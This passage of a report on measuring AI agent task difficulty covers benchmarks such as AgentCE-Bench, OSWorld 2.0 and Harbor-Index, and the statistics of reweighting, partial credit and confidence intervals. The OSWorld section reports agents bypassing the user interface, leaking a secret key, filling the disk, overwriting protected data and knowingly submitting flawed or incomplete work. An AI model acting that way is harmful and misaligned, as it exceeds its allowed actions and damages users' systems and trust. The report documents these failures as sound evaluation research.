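where H is the number of hidden slots. Only one of these combinations is right. *AgentCE-Bench* includes an example with five hidden slots and 15 decoys, split 7, 5, 2, 1 and 0, which leaves 8 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 288 combinations. If all 15 decoys were in one slot, there would be 16 combinations, and with three in each slot there would be 1,024. The same decoy budget can therefore produce tasks of quite different complexity. A good agent doesn't try every combination, because running totals rule out many at once. It couldn't try them all anyway, since it has a limited number of global checks and each check returns only yes or no.

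Adding hidden slots makes a task longer, but its decisions depend on one another only if it also has decoys. Without decoys, every factor in the formula is 1, meaning the local rules leave only one candidate per slot. The agent could then fill the slots in any order, or separate copies of it could fill one each. By METR's definition, this would be a list of short tasks rather than one long-horizon task.

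The designers ran 13 openly available models on 324 tasks, one for each combination of six slot counts, nine decoy budgets and six subject areas. The newest models date from February 2026. In the Qwen names, the number before "B" is the model's total parameter count in billions.

| Model | Completion rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.9% | 234 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 75.0% | 156 |
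| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.7% | 175 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 69.1% | 165 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.6% | 436 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 57.1% | 454 |
| GLM-4.7 | 46.9% | 191 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46.0% | 134 |
| MiniMax M2 | 44.1% | 357 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.1% | 145 |
| MiroThinker-mini | 10.2% | 228 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.4% | 174 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.6% | 284 |

The evidence that decoys make tasks harder is fairly direct. With 15 hidden slots, the scores of three Qwen models fell steadily as the decoy budget rose from 0 to 25. The designers' controlled test of slots held decoys at zero and measured only the number of steps, which grew roughly in line with the number of slots. This confirms that more slots make tasks longer, which is nearly true by definition. In the main results, the stronger models did worse as either the number of slots or the decoy budget increased.

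Each combination of slots and decoys has only six tasks per model. A model that solves three of the six could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%, so the published grid can't show exactly where a model starts to fail. Pooling the results helps a lot, because it gives 54 tasks for each number of hidden slots and 36 for each decoy budget.

Two tasks with the same settings can differ in difficulty. The generator first looks for decoys that break no rule while later slots are empty, because an agent cannot detect these early. If it finds none within 30 tries, it relaxes this condition in stages, then drops it after 70 tries. Some decoys are therefore much easier to detect than others, but the decoy budget counts them all equally.

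### Four generated levels in Agentick

*Agentick* (Creus Castanyer, Berseth and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of decision with less control over each. The suite has 37 tasks in small grid worlds, divided into six categories: navigation, planning, reasoning, memory, generalisation, and working with or against other agents. In one puzzle, the agent has to find a gold key and open a gold door, then find a red key and open a red door to reach the goal. A program generates every layout from a random seed, so the designers can make as many versions of a task as they need.

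Each task has four difficulty levels, from easy to expert. Higher levels have larger grids, more objects, more complex constraints and longer episodes. Agents attempt 25 fixed layouts per task and level, which makes 925 attempts per level and 3,700 in total. Mean success falls from 54.8% on the easiest level to 33.4%, 21.5% and 17.3% on the next three.

The levels are in the right order but unevenly spaced. In log-odds, the scale used for METR's curve, the three drops in success from one level to the next are 0.88, 0.60 and 0.27. The last drop is less than a third as large as the first, so the expert level is only a little harder than the one below it. A floor effect may explain part of this, because a task that agents always fail at the third level cannot lower the average further at the fourth.

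A higher level changes several things at once, so these results cannot show which change caused the drop. An agent might fail at the expert level because it has more constraints to satisfy or just because the map is larger. *AgentCE-Bench* can separate such causes, but it tests only one type of problem.

The scaffold also affects how hard an Agentick task is. The suite's two built-in scaffolds have no memory, so a language model sees only the current state at each step. Four of the 37 tasks are meant to test whether an agent retains information, and a model without memory may fail them however capable it is. Models scored three to ten times higher when the scaffold prompted them to reason before acting. They also did consistently better with a map drawn in text characters than with a description in ordinary language, although the tasks required the same decisions.

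Creus Castanyer and colleagues report the main scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of a program written to solve the task. The best agent, a small Qwen model trained on 250,000 example moves from those programs, scored 0.447. The best language model without such training, GPT-5 mini, scored 0.309. They tested only small or inexpensive language models, so the 2026 scores don't show what the strongest models could do.

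Both suites leave out much of what makes office work difficult. The rules in AgentCE-Bench are explicit and consistent, every task has one right answer, and nothing changes while the agent works. Agentick adds chance, hidden parts of the map and other characters, but the characters follow scripts. Neither suite requires an agent to decide which of two conflicting emails is current, or to notice that its instructions are incomplete. The designers can count the decisions because they have removed this ambiguity.

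### Realistic office work in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0*, the source of the expense claim described earlier, keeps the ambiguity and labels it. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld, and nearly 70% take more than an hour. Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after learning the software from tutorials and documentation. XLANG Lab also asked a language model for ideas, but its proposals tended to combine unrelated operations and fail to account for other valid solutions. Two people then completed every task to check that it was solvable and fairly scored.

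The lab runs its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, so it can control what each contains and score the final state. It can also send the agent new messages during a task. Some tasks have a simulated user, a language model that answers the agent's questions using only the facts the designers gave it.

XLANG Lab labels each task with one or more of ten "challenge phenomena". There are 290 labels in all, or about 2.7 per task.

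| Label | What the agent has to do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | Combine information from several documents or applications | 46 |
| Visual-spatial precision | Get shapes, positions or layouts exactly right | 45 |
| Implicit-state inference | Find facts that the instructions do not give | 43 |
| Multi-item state tracking | Keep track of many items | 43 |
| Conflict disambiguation | Choose between outdated or contradictory information | 39 |
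| Multimodal editing | Edit images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 |
| Tutorial following | Learn a procedure from a guide | 22 |
| Dynamic environment | React to information that arrives during the task | 10 |
| Streaming interaction | Act on a screen that keeps changing | 6 |
| Proactive interaction | Ask the user when something is missing or unclear | 6 |

Visual precision, media editing and streaming mostly test perception and timing rather than decision-making. Neither the time a human takes nor a count of decisions would measure those skills.

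The scores below are from June 2026. All runs had a limit of 500 steps. "Batched" means the agent could make several tool calls per step. The last column is the average cost of an attempt divided by the completion rate.

| Model | Tool calls | Completion rate | Partial credit | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | $350 |
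| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | $180 |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | $200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Single | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76 | $410 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 13.9% | 49.1% | $36 | $260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 | $270 |
| MiniMax M3 | Single | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 | $50 |
| Kimi 2.6 | Single | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 | $140 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | Single | 2.8% | 21.5% | $4 | $140 |

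MiniMax M3 is by far the cheapest per completed task, but someone would have to check about 22 attempts to find a correct one, and the table does not include that labour. The leading models had completed 79% to 83% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, so basic computer control is not the main obstacle. The step limit is not the main obstacle either, at least for GPT-5.5, which completed about 14% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps.

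A low score on tasks with a certain label doesn't show that the labelled feature caused the failures. For example, an agent may fail before it reaches a task's conflicting emails, or bypass them. XLANG Lab therefore examined the runs of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and sorted them into three groups for each label. A run counted as "handled" if the agent met the feature and coped with it, "blocked" if the agent met the feature and failed because of it, and "untested" if the agent never reached the feature, bypassed it, or failed for another reason.

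XLANG Lab concludes that all three agents are weakest at inferring unstated facts, tracking many items, resolving conflicts and keeping up with changes. All four skills depend on an accurate picture of a situation that the instructions do not fully describe. The average partial scores support this conclusion less clearly. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both earned 45% to 46% on tasks that change midway, only a few points below their overall averages. Opus 4.7 scored slightly lower, 43.9%, on visual precision, which is not one of the four skills. Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by 52.0% to 43.1% on tasks that require asking the user a question, but only six tasks have this label, so one or two could account for the gap.

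Individual runs show the specific mistakes agents make. In one purchasing task, a new rule arrives by team chat while the agent is handling another request, and a later message changes the budget and the list of permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals. In a visa-related application that lacks financial evidence, weaker agents submitted the incomplete form when they should have asked the user for the document.

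Agents also rarely correct themselves. Error recovery and repair made up less than 7% of every model's activity. In a computer-aided design task, agents read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry. Sometimes an agent noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

When agents got stuck, they often resorted to workarounds. In about a third of the 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the interface a user would see, for example by extracting data from a web page's internal state. One agent published a software project with a secret access key in one of its files. Another downloaded 372 megabytes of audio after seeing that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space. An agent can do this kind of damage while meeting every requirement of the task, so XLANG Lab reports it separately from the completion rate.

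### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for agents

In XLANG Lab's comparison of human and agent difficulty, 44.4% of the tasks that are easy for people were hard for agents, as were 57.4% of medium tasks (those that take a person between half an hour and two hours) and 76.3% of the tasks that are hard for people. The lab called a task hard for agents if five models averaged less than 0.3 partial credit on it, and easy if they averaged more than 0.7.

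Human time therefore predicts difficulty, but many short tasks are much harder for agents than their length suggests. XLANG Lab attributes the extra difficulty mainly to perception and timing, as with the drifting advertisement on the hotel-booking page. An agent that works from occasional screenshots also cannot reliably check an edited video, which a person can do at a glance.

The figure for short tasks rests on very little data. If the comparison covers all 108 tasks, the published percentages fit only one split, with nine easy, 61 medium and 38 hard tasks for people. Of the nine easy tasks, one was easy for agents, four were medium and four were hard. Four out of nine is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The figure also depends on the cut-offs. No model in the study averaged more than 55% partial credit, so few tasks of any length could reach the 0.7 needed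 to count as easy for agents. The medium group is better evidence of a mismatch, since 35 of its 61 tasks were hard for agents.

XLANG Lab contrasts its result with METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), in which success on software tasks depended mainly on how long the tasks took people. The two results are compatible. Software tasks consist mostly of text, which an agent can read as easily as a person can, so human time may be a good guide to the remaining difficulty. Some features of desktop work are hard for agents but take people almost no time to handle, so human time doesn't measure the difficulty they add.

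### What else makes a task hard

Even in software, tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. Something other than human time must separate the hard tasks from the easy ones in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between about two and 30 minutes. Their statistical model accounts for such differences but doesn't explain them, because it includes no information about what the difficult tasks have in common.

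Researchers have suggested several explanations. One is messiness, meaning features of ordinary work such as incomplete instructions or the need to deal with other people. METR has found that agents do worse on its messier tasks. Other explanations are how easily someone can check the result and how much the task differs from anything the model has seen. These explanations overlap because messy work is often hard to check, and a new kind of problem rarely has a ready-made test for the answer.

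To find out whether a feature matters beyond length, an analyst could add it to the Rasch model from the previous section:

log-odds of success = ability − f(human time) − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ − …

Here f is the average difficulty of tasks with a given human time. Each x is 1 if a task has a certain feature and 0 otherwise, and its weight w is the extra difficulty the feature adds. If conflicting information had a weight of 0.7, an agent with a 50% chance of completing an ordinary two-hour task would have a 33% chance of completing one with conflicting information. A weight near zero would mean that human time already reflects the feature.

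The weights are hard to estimate. Features tend to occur together and to be more common in long tasks, and statistics cannot separate the effects of two features that always appear in the same tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* has ten labels for 108 tasks, and two of the labels apply to only six tasks each. A suite designed to measure the weights would need many more tasks, preferably in pairs that differ in a single feature. Such pairs are easy to produce with generated tasks, as *AgentCE-Bench* does when it adds decoys while keeping the number of slots fixed. Realistic tasks would each have to be written twice, for instance once with consistent emails and once with contradictory ones.

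### Judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update

Some work produces results that no program can check, and AI research involves a good deal of it. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR looked at capabilities relevant to speeding up that research. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks they used.

In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. By contrast, time horizons on checkable tasks have kept growing rapidly.

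A likely reason for the contrast is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training process rewards its successes. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. If this explanation is right, the ease of checking a skill determines both how well evaluators can measure it and how much practice models have had at it.

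Two tasks are too few to establish that. Designing an evaluation also requires originality and knowledge of what METR already has, so any of these could explain the poor result. The models did poorly on this task, but we can't tell how far their designs fell short of "useful" because Newsroom America doesn't report how many designs there were or what scale METR's researchers used to score them.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Such tests are expensive to run because each score requires an expert's time and experts may disagree. Evaluators can add decoys to a timetable with almost no extra work, but an expert must read every new answer to a judgement task.

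## How a score over mixed difficulty hides failures

Evaluators who sort their tasks by difficulty, measured by the time a human needs or the decisions involved, often still publish one success rate for the whole suite. That rate depends on both the agent and the suite's mix of easy and hard tasks. Changing the mix can reverse the ranking of two agents even if neither agent has changed.

### Two agents and two mixes of tasks

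To get a suite's overall score, multiply the agent's success rate on each level by that level's share of the tasks, and add up the results:

overall score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_L p_L

Here p₁ is the success rate on the first level, w₁ is that level's share of the tasks, and the L shares add up to 1. This is arithmetic, so it holds for any agent and any way of dividing the tasks.

The table gives an invented example with two agents. The mixes show the percentages of easy, medium and hard tasks.

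| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall, 70/20/10 mix | Overall, 20/30/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 98% | 80% | 10% | 85.6% | 48.6% |
| Agent B | 90% | 80% | 40% | 83.0% | 62.0% |

In the 70/20/10 mix, A scores 0.7 × 98 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 = 85.6% and leads B by 2.6 points. Hard tasks can add at most ten points to a score in this mix, so A loses only nine points by failing 90% of them. When half the tasks are hard, B leads by 13.4 points.

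The agents are equal on medium tasks, so A's lead in percentage points is 8 × (share of easy tasks) − 30 × (share of hard tasks). A scores higher overall only if easy tasks are more than 3.75 times as common as hard ones. Each of the two rankings is correct for work with the same mix of difficulties as its suite.

An organisation can reweight the score to match its own work. It sorts a sample of recent jobs into the same levels, counts the share in each, and uses those shares in the formula instead of the suite's. A rough count is often enough. For example, a firm with roughly twice as many easy jobs as hard ones can tell that B would complete more of its jobs without knowing the exact shares.

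Reweighting requires a success rate for every level, because nobody can recover the 90%, 80% and 40% from the overall 83.0%. It can also make the result much less precise. If the 70/20/10 suite has 100 tasks, B's score of 83% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Its reweighted score of 62% has a margin of about 16 points, because half the weight now falls on ten hard tasks. Reweighting can't help if the suite has no tasks at a level the organisation needs, or if its tasks are as long as the organisation's own but of a different kind.

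### Rankings on short and very long tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested whether real rankings change in this way. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 99 in each of four groups sorted by estimated human completion time. Ten openly available models attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The table shows success rates for six of the models in the simpler scaffold, with the average over the four groups in the last column.

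| Model | Up to 5 min | 5 to 30 min | 30 to 120 min | Over 120 min | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% | 88.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% | 82.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 52.5% | 62.6% | 55.6% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 59.6% | 44.4% | 51.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% | 44.9% |

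GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest. Its score fell by 28 points, which is far too much to be chance, but its first place is uncertain. It led by one percentage point on 99 tasks, or about one task, and elsewhere the paper lists it at 91% on the short tasks, behind the same three models that beat it on the long ones.

The comparison between Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B is stronger evidence for testing at the right length. They were nearly tied on the shortest tasks, but Llama was 20 points ahead on the longest, where the confidence intervals do not overlap. Someone who tested them only on short tasks would have had no reason to prefer Llama.

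Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 32B have almost the same overall score, 61.1% and 59.1%, but they are good at different things. On tasks over half an hour, Mistral completed 69.7% of the software work and Qwen 21.2%. Qwen led on web research by 65.2% to 45.5%.

### When the type of task changes with its length

GLM-4.5 Air's weakness was in longer web research, not in long tasks generally. On tasks over half an hour, it was one point behind MiniMax M2.5 in both software and document processing. Almost the whole gap came from web research, where GLM passed 50.0% and MiniMax 79.3%. GLM failed only about five of the 99 shortest tasks, so it must have passed most of the short web research. A firm that wants an agent for long software tasks could ignore this weakness.

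Longer tasks usually differ from short ones in other ways too, so a difference in success rate between levels doesn't show that length caused it. Khanal and colleagues put equal numbers of tasks from each field into every length group, so the mix of fields doesn't change with length. But the work within each field still does. A short software task might be fixing a bug in a single function, while a very long one might be moving a program from Python 2 to Python 3. Each run also had a limit of 120,000 input tokens, which an agent is more likely to reach on a long task. The lower success rate on long tasks could come from the length, the kind of work or the token limit.

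In document processing, average partial credit across the ten models fell only from 0.74 on the shortest tasks to 0.71 on the longest, while in software it fell from 0.90 to 0.44. Models read reports much faster than people do. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25.

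Researchers can isolate the effect of length by keeping the kind of task fixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this in 10,664 runs, using families of generated tasks with adjustable length. Success fell steadily with length wherever the task was not trivial for the model. This is better evidence that length itself causes failures, though only for artificial tasks of those kinds.

### Partial credit and finished work

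Reporting scores by difficulty level does not help much if the scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks, because an agent can then score well while completing few of them. *OSWORLD 2.0* has about 27 checkpoints per task. If an agent passed each checkpoint 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would earn 97% partial credit but complete only 0.97²⁷, or 44%, of the tasks. Real errors tend to cluster in certain tasks, which raises the completion rate above this estimate, but it can still be far below the partial-credit score.

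The weights of a task's parts can also be misleading. In one task by Khanal and colleagues, the agent has to fix code that queries a database too often. It earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the queries, 0.20 for preserving the data and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent that speeds up the code but corrupts the data would still earn at least 0.60.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) compares partial credit with full passes for four recent models on 50 simulated banking tasks, with eight attempts per task. On the 25 tasks where the user gives all instructions at the start, Gemini 4 Argon had higher average partial credit than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 to 0.438), but Opus had more full passes (42.0% to 38.5%). Of 200 attempts per model, 28 of Gemini's and four of Opus's received between zero and full credit, averaging about 0.9. The confidence intervals overlap widely,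 so neither model is clearly better, but the choice of score can change which one appears to lead.

An attempt can look nearly finished and still do harm. In one banking task, the agent has to divide $40,000 among three partners. All 32 attempts by the four models paid out the right total, so a check of the total would have passed them all. But in 15 of them, one partner received $165 too much and the other two received too little, apparently because the agent had left a $275 receivable out of the calculation.

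Rupawalla guards against this by setting the whole score to zero if an attempt fails a mandatory requirement. On the single-instruction tasks, these requirements include a correct main decision and the actions that carry it out. Agents made an acceptable decision in 574 of 800 attempts but did not complete the actions in 173 of those (30%). *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a suite of web tasks, uses a milder safeguard: if a requirement fails, any later requirement that depends on it also counts as failed, so an agent gets no credit for work that relies on a mistake.

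Partial credit is still useful when nearly every attempt fails. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the first version of the command-line suite described earlier, 17 models passed an average of 6.4% of tasks and the best passed 28.3%. Many of the failed runs had made real progress before running out of time, which a pass rate alone would not show. (This suite counts a score of 0.95 or more as a pass, so its pass rates are slightly more generous than a strict completion rate.)

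Partial completion can also matter to a user who plans to finish the work. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compared two agents, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on 23 prompts. Both completed 26% of them, but including partial completions raises NanoBot's figure to 43% and leaves OpenClaw's unchanged. The partial results could save some time for a person who checks and completes them, but they are useless to someone who needs the agent to work alone.

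### Differences within a level

A completion rate can hide large differences between tasks, even when the tasks are of similar length. In the METR results described earlier, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. The average for such a level is near 50%, which could be mistaken for a 50% chance of success on each task. A firm whose jobs resemble the tasks GPT-5 always fails would have a success rate close to zero, and trying again would not help.

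The same thing happens with newer models. Rupawalla counted how often each model passed each of 25 banking tasks. In these tasks, a simulated colleague answers questions and changes instructions along the way.

| Model | Completion rate | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed 1 to 7 times | Tasks passed all 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 7 | 16 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 11 | 9 | 5 |
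| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 3 | 22 | 0 |

Opus and Sol have nearly the same completion rate, but Sol's successes are concentrated in fewer tasks. If a bank can identify the few kinds of work Sol does consistently, Sol could be the better choice. Grok passed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but none every time, so a bank would have to check every result. Eight passes out of eight don't prove that an agent is reliable, since one with a true success rate of 69% would do that about one time in twenty.

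Tasks that an agent never passes often have something in common. All four models failed one single-instruction task in all 32 attempts. In the run Rupawalla traced, the agent read the amount already drawn on a loan but left it out when calculating the remaining credit. If evaluators find that an agent's constant failures share a feature like this, they can give those tasks their own level so that an average no longer hides the failures.

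### Levels with too few tasks

Dividing a suite more finely leaves fewer tasks at each level. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take people one to four hours. The horizons of the leading models were in that range for most of 2025. An agent that passes seven of 14 tasks could have a true success rate from about 23% to 77%.

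Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours but none between two and four hours. Only six tasks were in the longer range, and a model with a true success rate of 39% would fail all six about one time in twenty. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic avoided training the model on such tasks for safety reasons. If so, the zero would have more to do with the type of task than its length.

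METR's curve includes only task length, so these failures counted as evidence that the model struggled with longer tasks. The curve fell below the model's actual success rates on shorter tasks and put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model had passed more than half of the tasks between one and two hours.

The post also argues that METR's exponential trend follows almost automatically from the shape of the curve. A METR employee replied with a different curve that produced a similar trend, so this part of the criticism is weak. But one co-author on METR's original paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks is one of the main reasons people read too much into the horizons.

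Evaluators with too few tasks in a level can write more, merge neighbouring levels, or use a statistical model that draws on results from the other levels. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), demonstrates such models, which also estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Such a statistical model can give narrower intervals than separate averages for each level, but only if its assumptions are right. METR's curve is a simple model of this kind, and six unusual tasks distorted its estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the levels around them.

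### Suites shortened for ranking

Long tasks are expensive to run, so researchers have looked for shorter suites that still rank agents correctly. A task helps separate two agents if one is likely to pass it and the other to fail. In item response theory, one attempt gives p(1 − p) units of information about an agent's ability, where p is the agent's chance of success. This is highest at p = 50%, where it equals 0.25. At 98% it is about 0.02, so about 13 such tasks give as much information as one task at 50%.

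If one agent is half a unit more able than another on the log-odds scale, it passes 62% of the time on tasks that the weaker agent passes 50% of the time, but only 98.8% of the time on tasks that the weaker agent passes 98% of the time. Few suites have enough tasks to detect a difference of 0.8 percentage points.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tested this idea with a rule that keeps only tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. Ndzomga used published results from eight agent benchmarks to compare rankings from the shortened suites with those from the full ones. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on the seven benchmarks that had enough tasks of medium difficulty. The rankings stayed very similar, with an average correlation of about 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. Keeping only the hardest tasks gave a correlation of only 0.64, because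 agents that fail all of them get the same score.

The shortened suites were much worse at predicting the agents' scores on the full suites than at predicting their rankings. In Ndzomga's tests, the best selection methods explained 90% of the variation in scores under the easiest conditions but only 65% when the new agents used an unfamiliar scaffold. The predicted rankings stayed much more accurate in the same test. Ndzomga therefore recommends the rule for leaderboards and says it is unsuitable for claims about absolute capability.

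A firm that wants to hand over routine work needs to know an agent's absolute success rate. Suppose an agent passes 65% of the tasks in a shortened suite, and the Rasch model predicts that it should pass 99% of the firm's much easier jobs. Suppose it also fails 3% of all tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as losing a connection or misreading a file name. Its score on the shortened suite falls only from 65% to 63%, which is easy to miss. On the routine jobs it falls from 99% to 96%, so the firm gets four times as many failures as it expected.

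To detect failures like these, evaluators have to test agents directly on many easy tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99% success rate would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length group. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be broken for the measurement to work. If 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

### Harbor-Index and the hardest tasks

Some designers leave out routine tasks on purpose. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, released in 2026, has 82 tasks chosen from 6,627 candidates in 54 existing benchmarks. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each candidate three times in each of two scaffolds. The designers kept a task only if at most six of these 18 attempts succeeded, which left 1,311. An automated check for broken tasks reduced these to 307. Human reviewers then selected 100, and 82 of those remained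 after further checks and repairs.

Selecting for difficulty also selects for broken tasks. The reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates they examined because nobody could pass them fairly or because an agent could pass without doing the work. In some GAIA2 tasks, events the agent had to respond to never happened, so every attempt timed out. Some SWE-bench Pro graders checked for exact wording that the instructions never mentioned. Broken tasks may be another reason Ndzomga got such poor rankings from the hardest tasks.

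GPT-5.5 had the best score on the final suite, passing 21 of 82 tasks (25.6%). On a sample that small, its true pass rate on tasks of this kind could be anywhere from about 17% to 36%. The score also depends on the time limits, which the designers usually set at 1.2 to 1.5 times the fastest model's running time. Of 1,414 attempts by nine models, 444 ran out of time without an answer. A slower agent might have finished some of those tasks with more time.

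GPT-5.5's score of 25.6% is low because Terminal-Bench removed every task that leading agents usually pass, so it does not show that the model fails three-quarters of its work. Harbor-Index is useful for seeing whether new models can do what earlier ones could not, but it does not measure performance on routine work. Easy tasks have zero weight in the average, and reweighting cannot recover their success rate because nobody measured it.

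METR makes a similar choice less strictly. It mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do within a year or two. It tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but acknowledges that selecting tasks this way could bias the results.

### Predicting difficulty before testing

Evaluators can sort tasks by pass rate only after several agents have attempted them, and an organisation usually has no such results for its own work. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the difficulty of coding tasks without running agents on them. They first used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of existing tasks from the published results of four coding benchmarks. They then had a language model rate each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easy the result is to check. Finally, they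 fitted a formula that predicts a task's difficulty from these features and a numerical summary of its text.

The predictions were judged by AUC, the chance that the method gave a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the method reached 0.84. Knowing only each agent's average success rate gave 0.72, and knowing every task's true Rasch difficulty would have given about 0.95.

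The method's predictions were less accurate for a benchmark outside its training data, with an AUC of about 0.67 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.72 on GSO, a set of problems about making programs faster. The language model's ratings alone did slightly better, at 0.70 and 0.74, and the simple averages scored 0.57 and 0.64. Ge and colleagues call these predictions a coarse first estimate, to be improved as real results come in.

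Some of the accuracy comes from information a firm may not have. The full method uses the existing code, the tests that a solution must pass and a reference solution. Before assigning a job to an agent, a firm normally has the description and the code but not the solution. When the language model rated tasks from the description alone, the AUC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.79.

AUC also measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. A method can sort tasks correctly from easy to hard and still predict too high a success rate for every task. A firm can therefore reasonably use predicted difficulty to sort its jobs into rough levels, but it still has to test an agent on a sample from each level to learn how often the agent succeeds.

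### What to report for each level

The table shows one way to report agent B's results from the example at the start of this section, assuming 100 tasks with one attempt at each.

| Level | Tasks | Completion rate | 95% confidence interval | Share of the suite | Share of the intended work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70 | 90% | 80% to 96% | 70% | 20% |
| Medium | 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% | 20% | 30% |
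| Hard | 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall, suite's mix | 100 | 83% | 76% to 90% | | |
| Overall, intended mix | 100 | 62% | 46% to 78% | | |

The intervals show that the evaluator needs more hard tasks before anyone relies on this agent for work in which half the tasks are hard. NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the news site Executive Gov.

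The report should say what the intervals cover. Keller and colleagues distinguish an agent's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An organisation needs the second figure because its own jobs will not be in the suite. The interval for that figure is normally wider because it includes the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. With several attempts per task, evaluators can calculate this interval as Rupawalla does, by repeatedly resampling whole tasks and keeping each task's attempts together.

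Readers also need to know how the evaluator defined the levels and chose the tasks, including whether anyone removed tasks for being too easy or too hard for agents. If the evaluator ran each task several times, the report should give the number of tasks in each level that the agent always, sometimes and never passed. It should show partial credit in a separate column from the completion rate. If a level contains several kinds of work, such as software and web research, the report should also give results and task counts for each kind.

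Evaluators should also publish the result of every attempt, along with the task, model and scaffold. Ndzomga asks benchmark operators for a single such file and notes that most do not provide one. With that file, an organisation could divide the tasks into difficulty levels that fit its own work, even if the evaluator grouped them differently.

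## Why success falls with task length, and how to measure repeatable success

Agents fail long tasks more often than short ones partly because a long task gives them more chances to make a mistake. The simplest model assumes every step has the same risk of a mistake and uses this to predict how quickly success falls with length. Its predictions for high success rates have been too optimistic, which matters to anyone who needs an agent to succeed nearly every time.

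### Many steps with the same risk

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability s, and a single mistake ruins the task. If mistakes at different steps are independent, then

probability of success = sⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of those tasks, it must get 99.99% of steps right.

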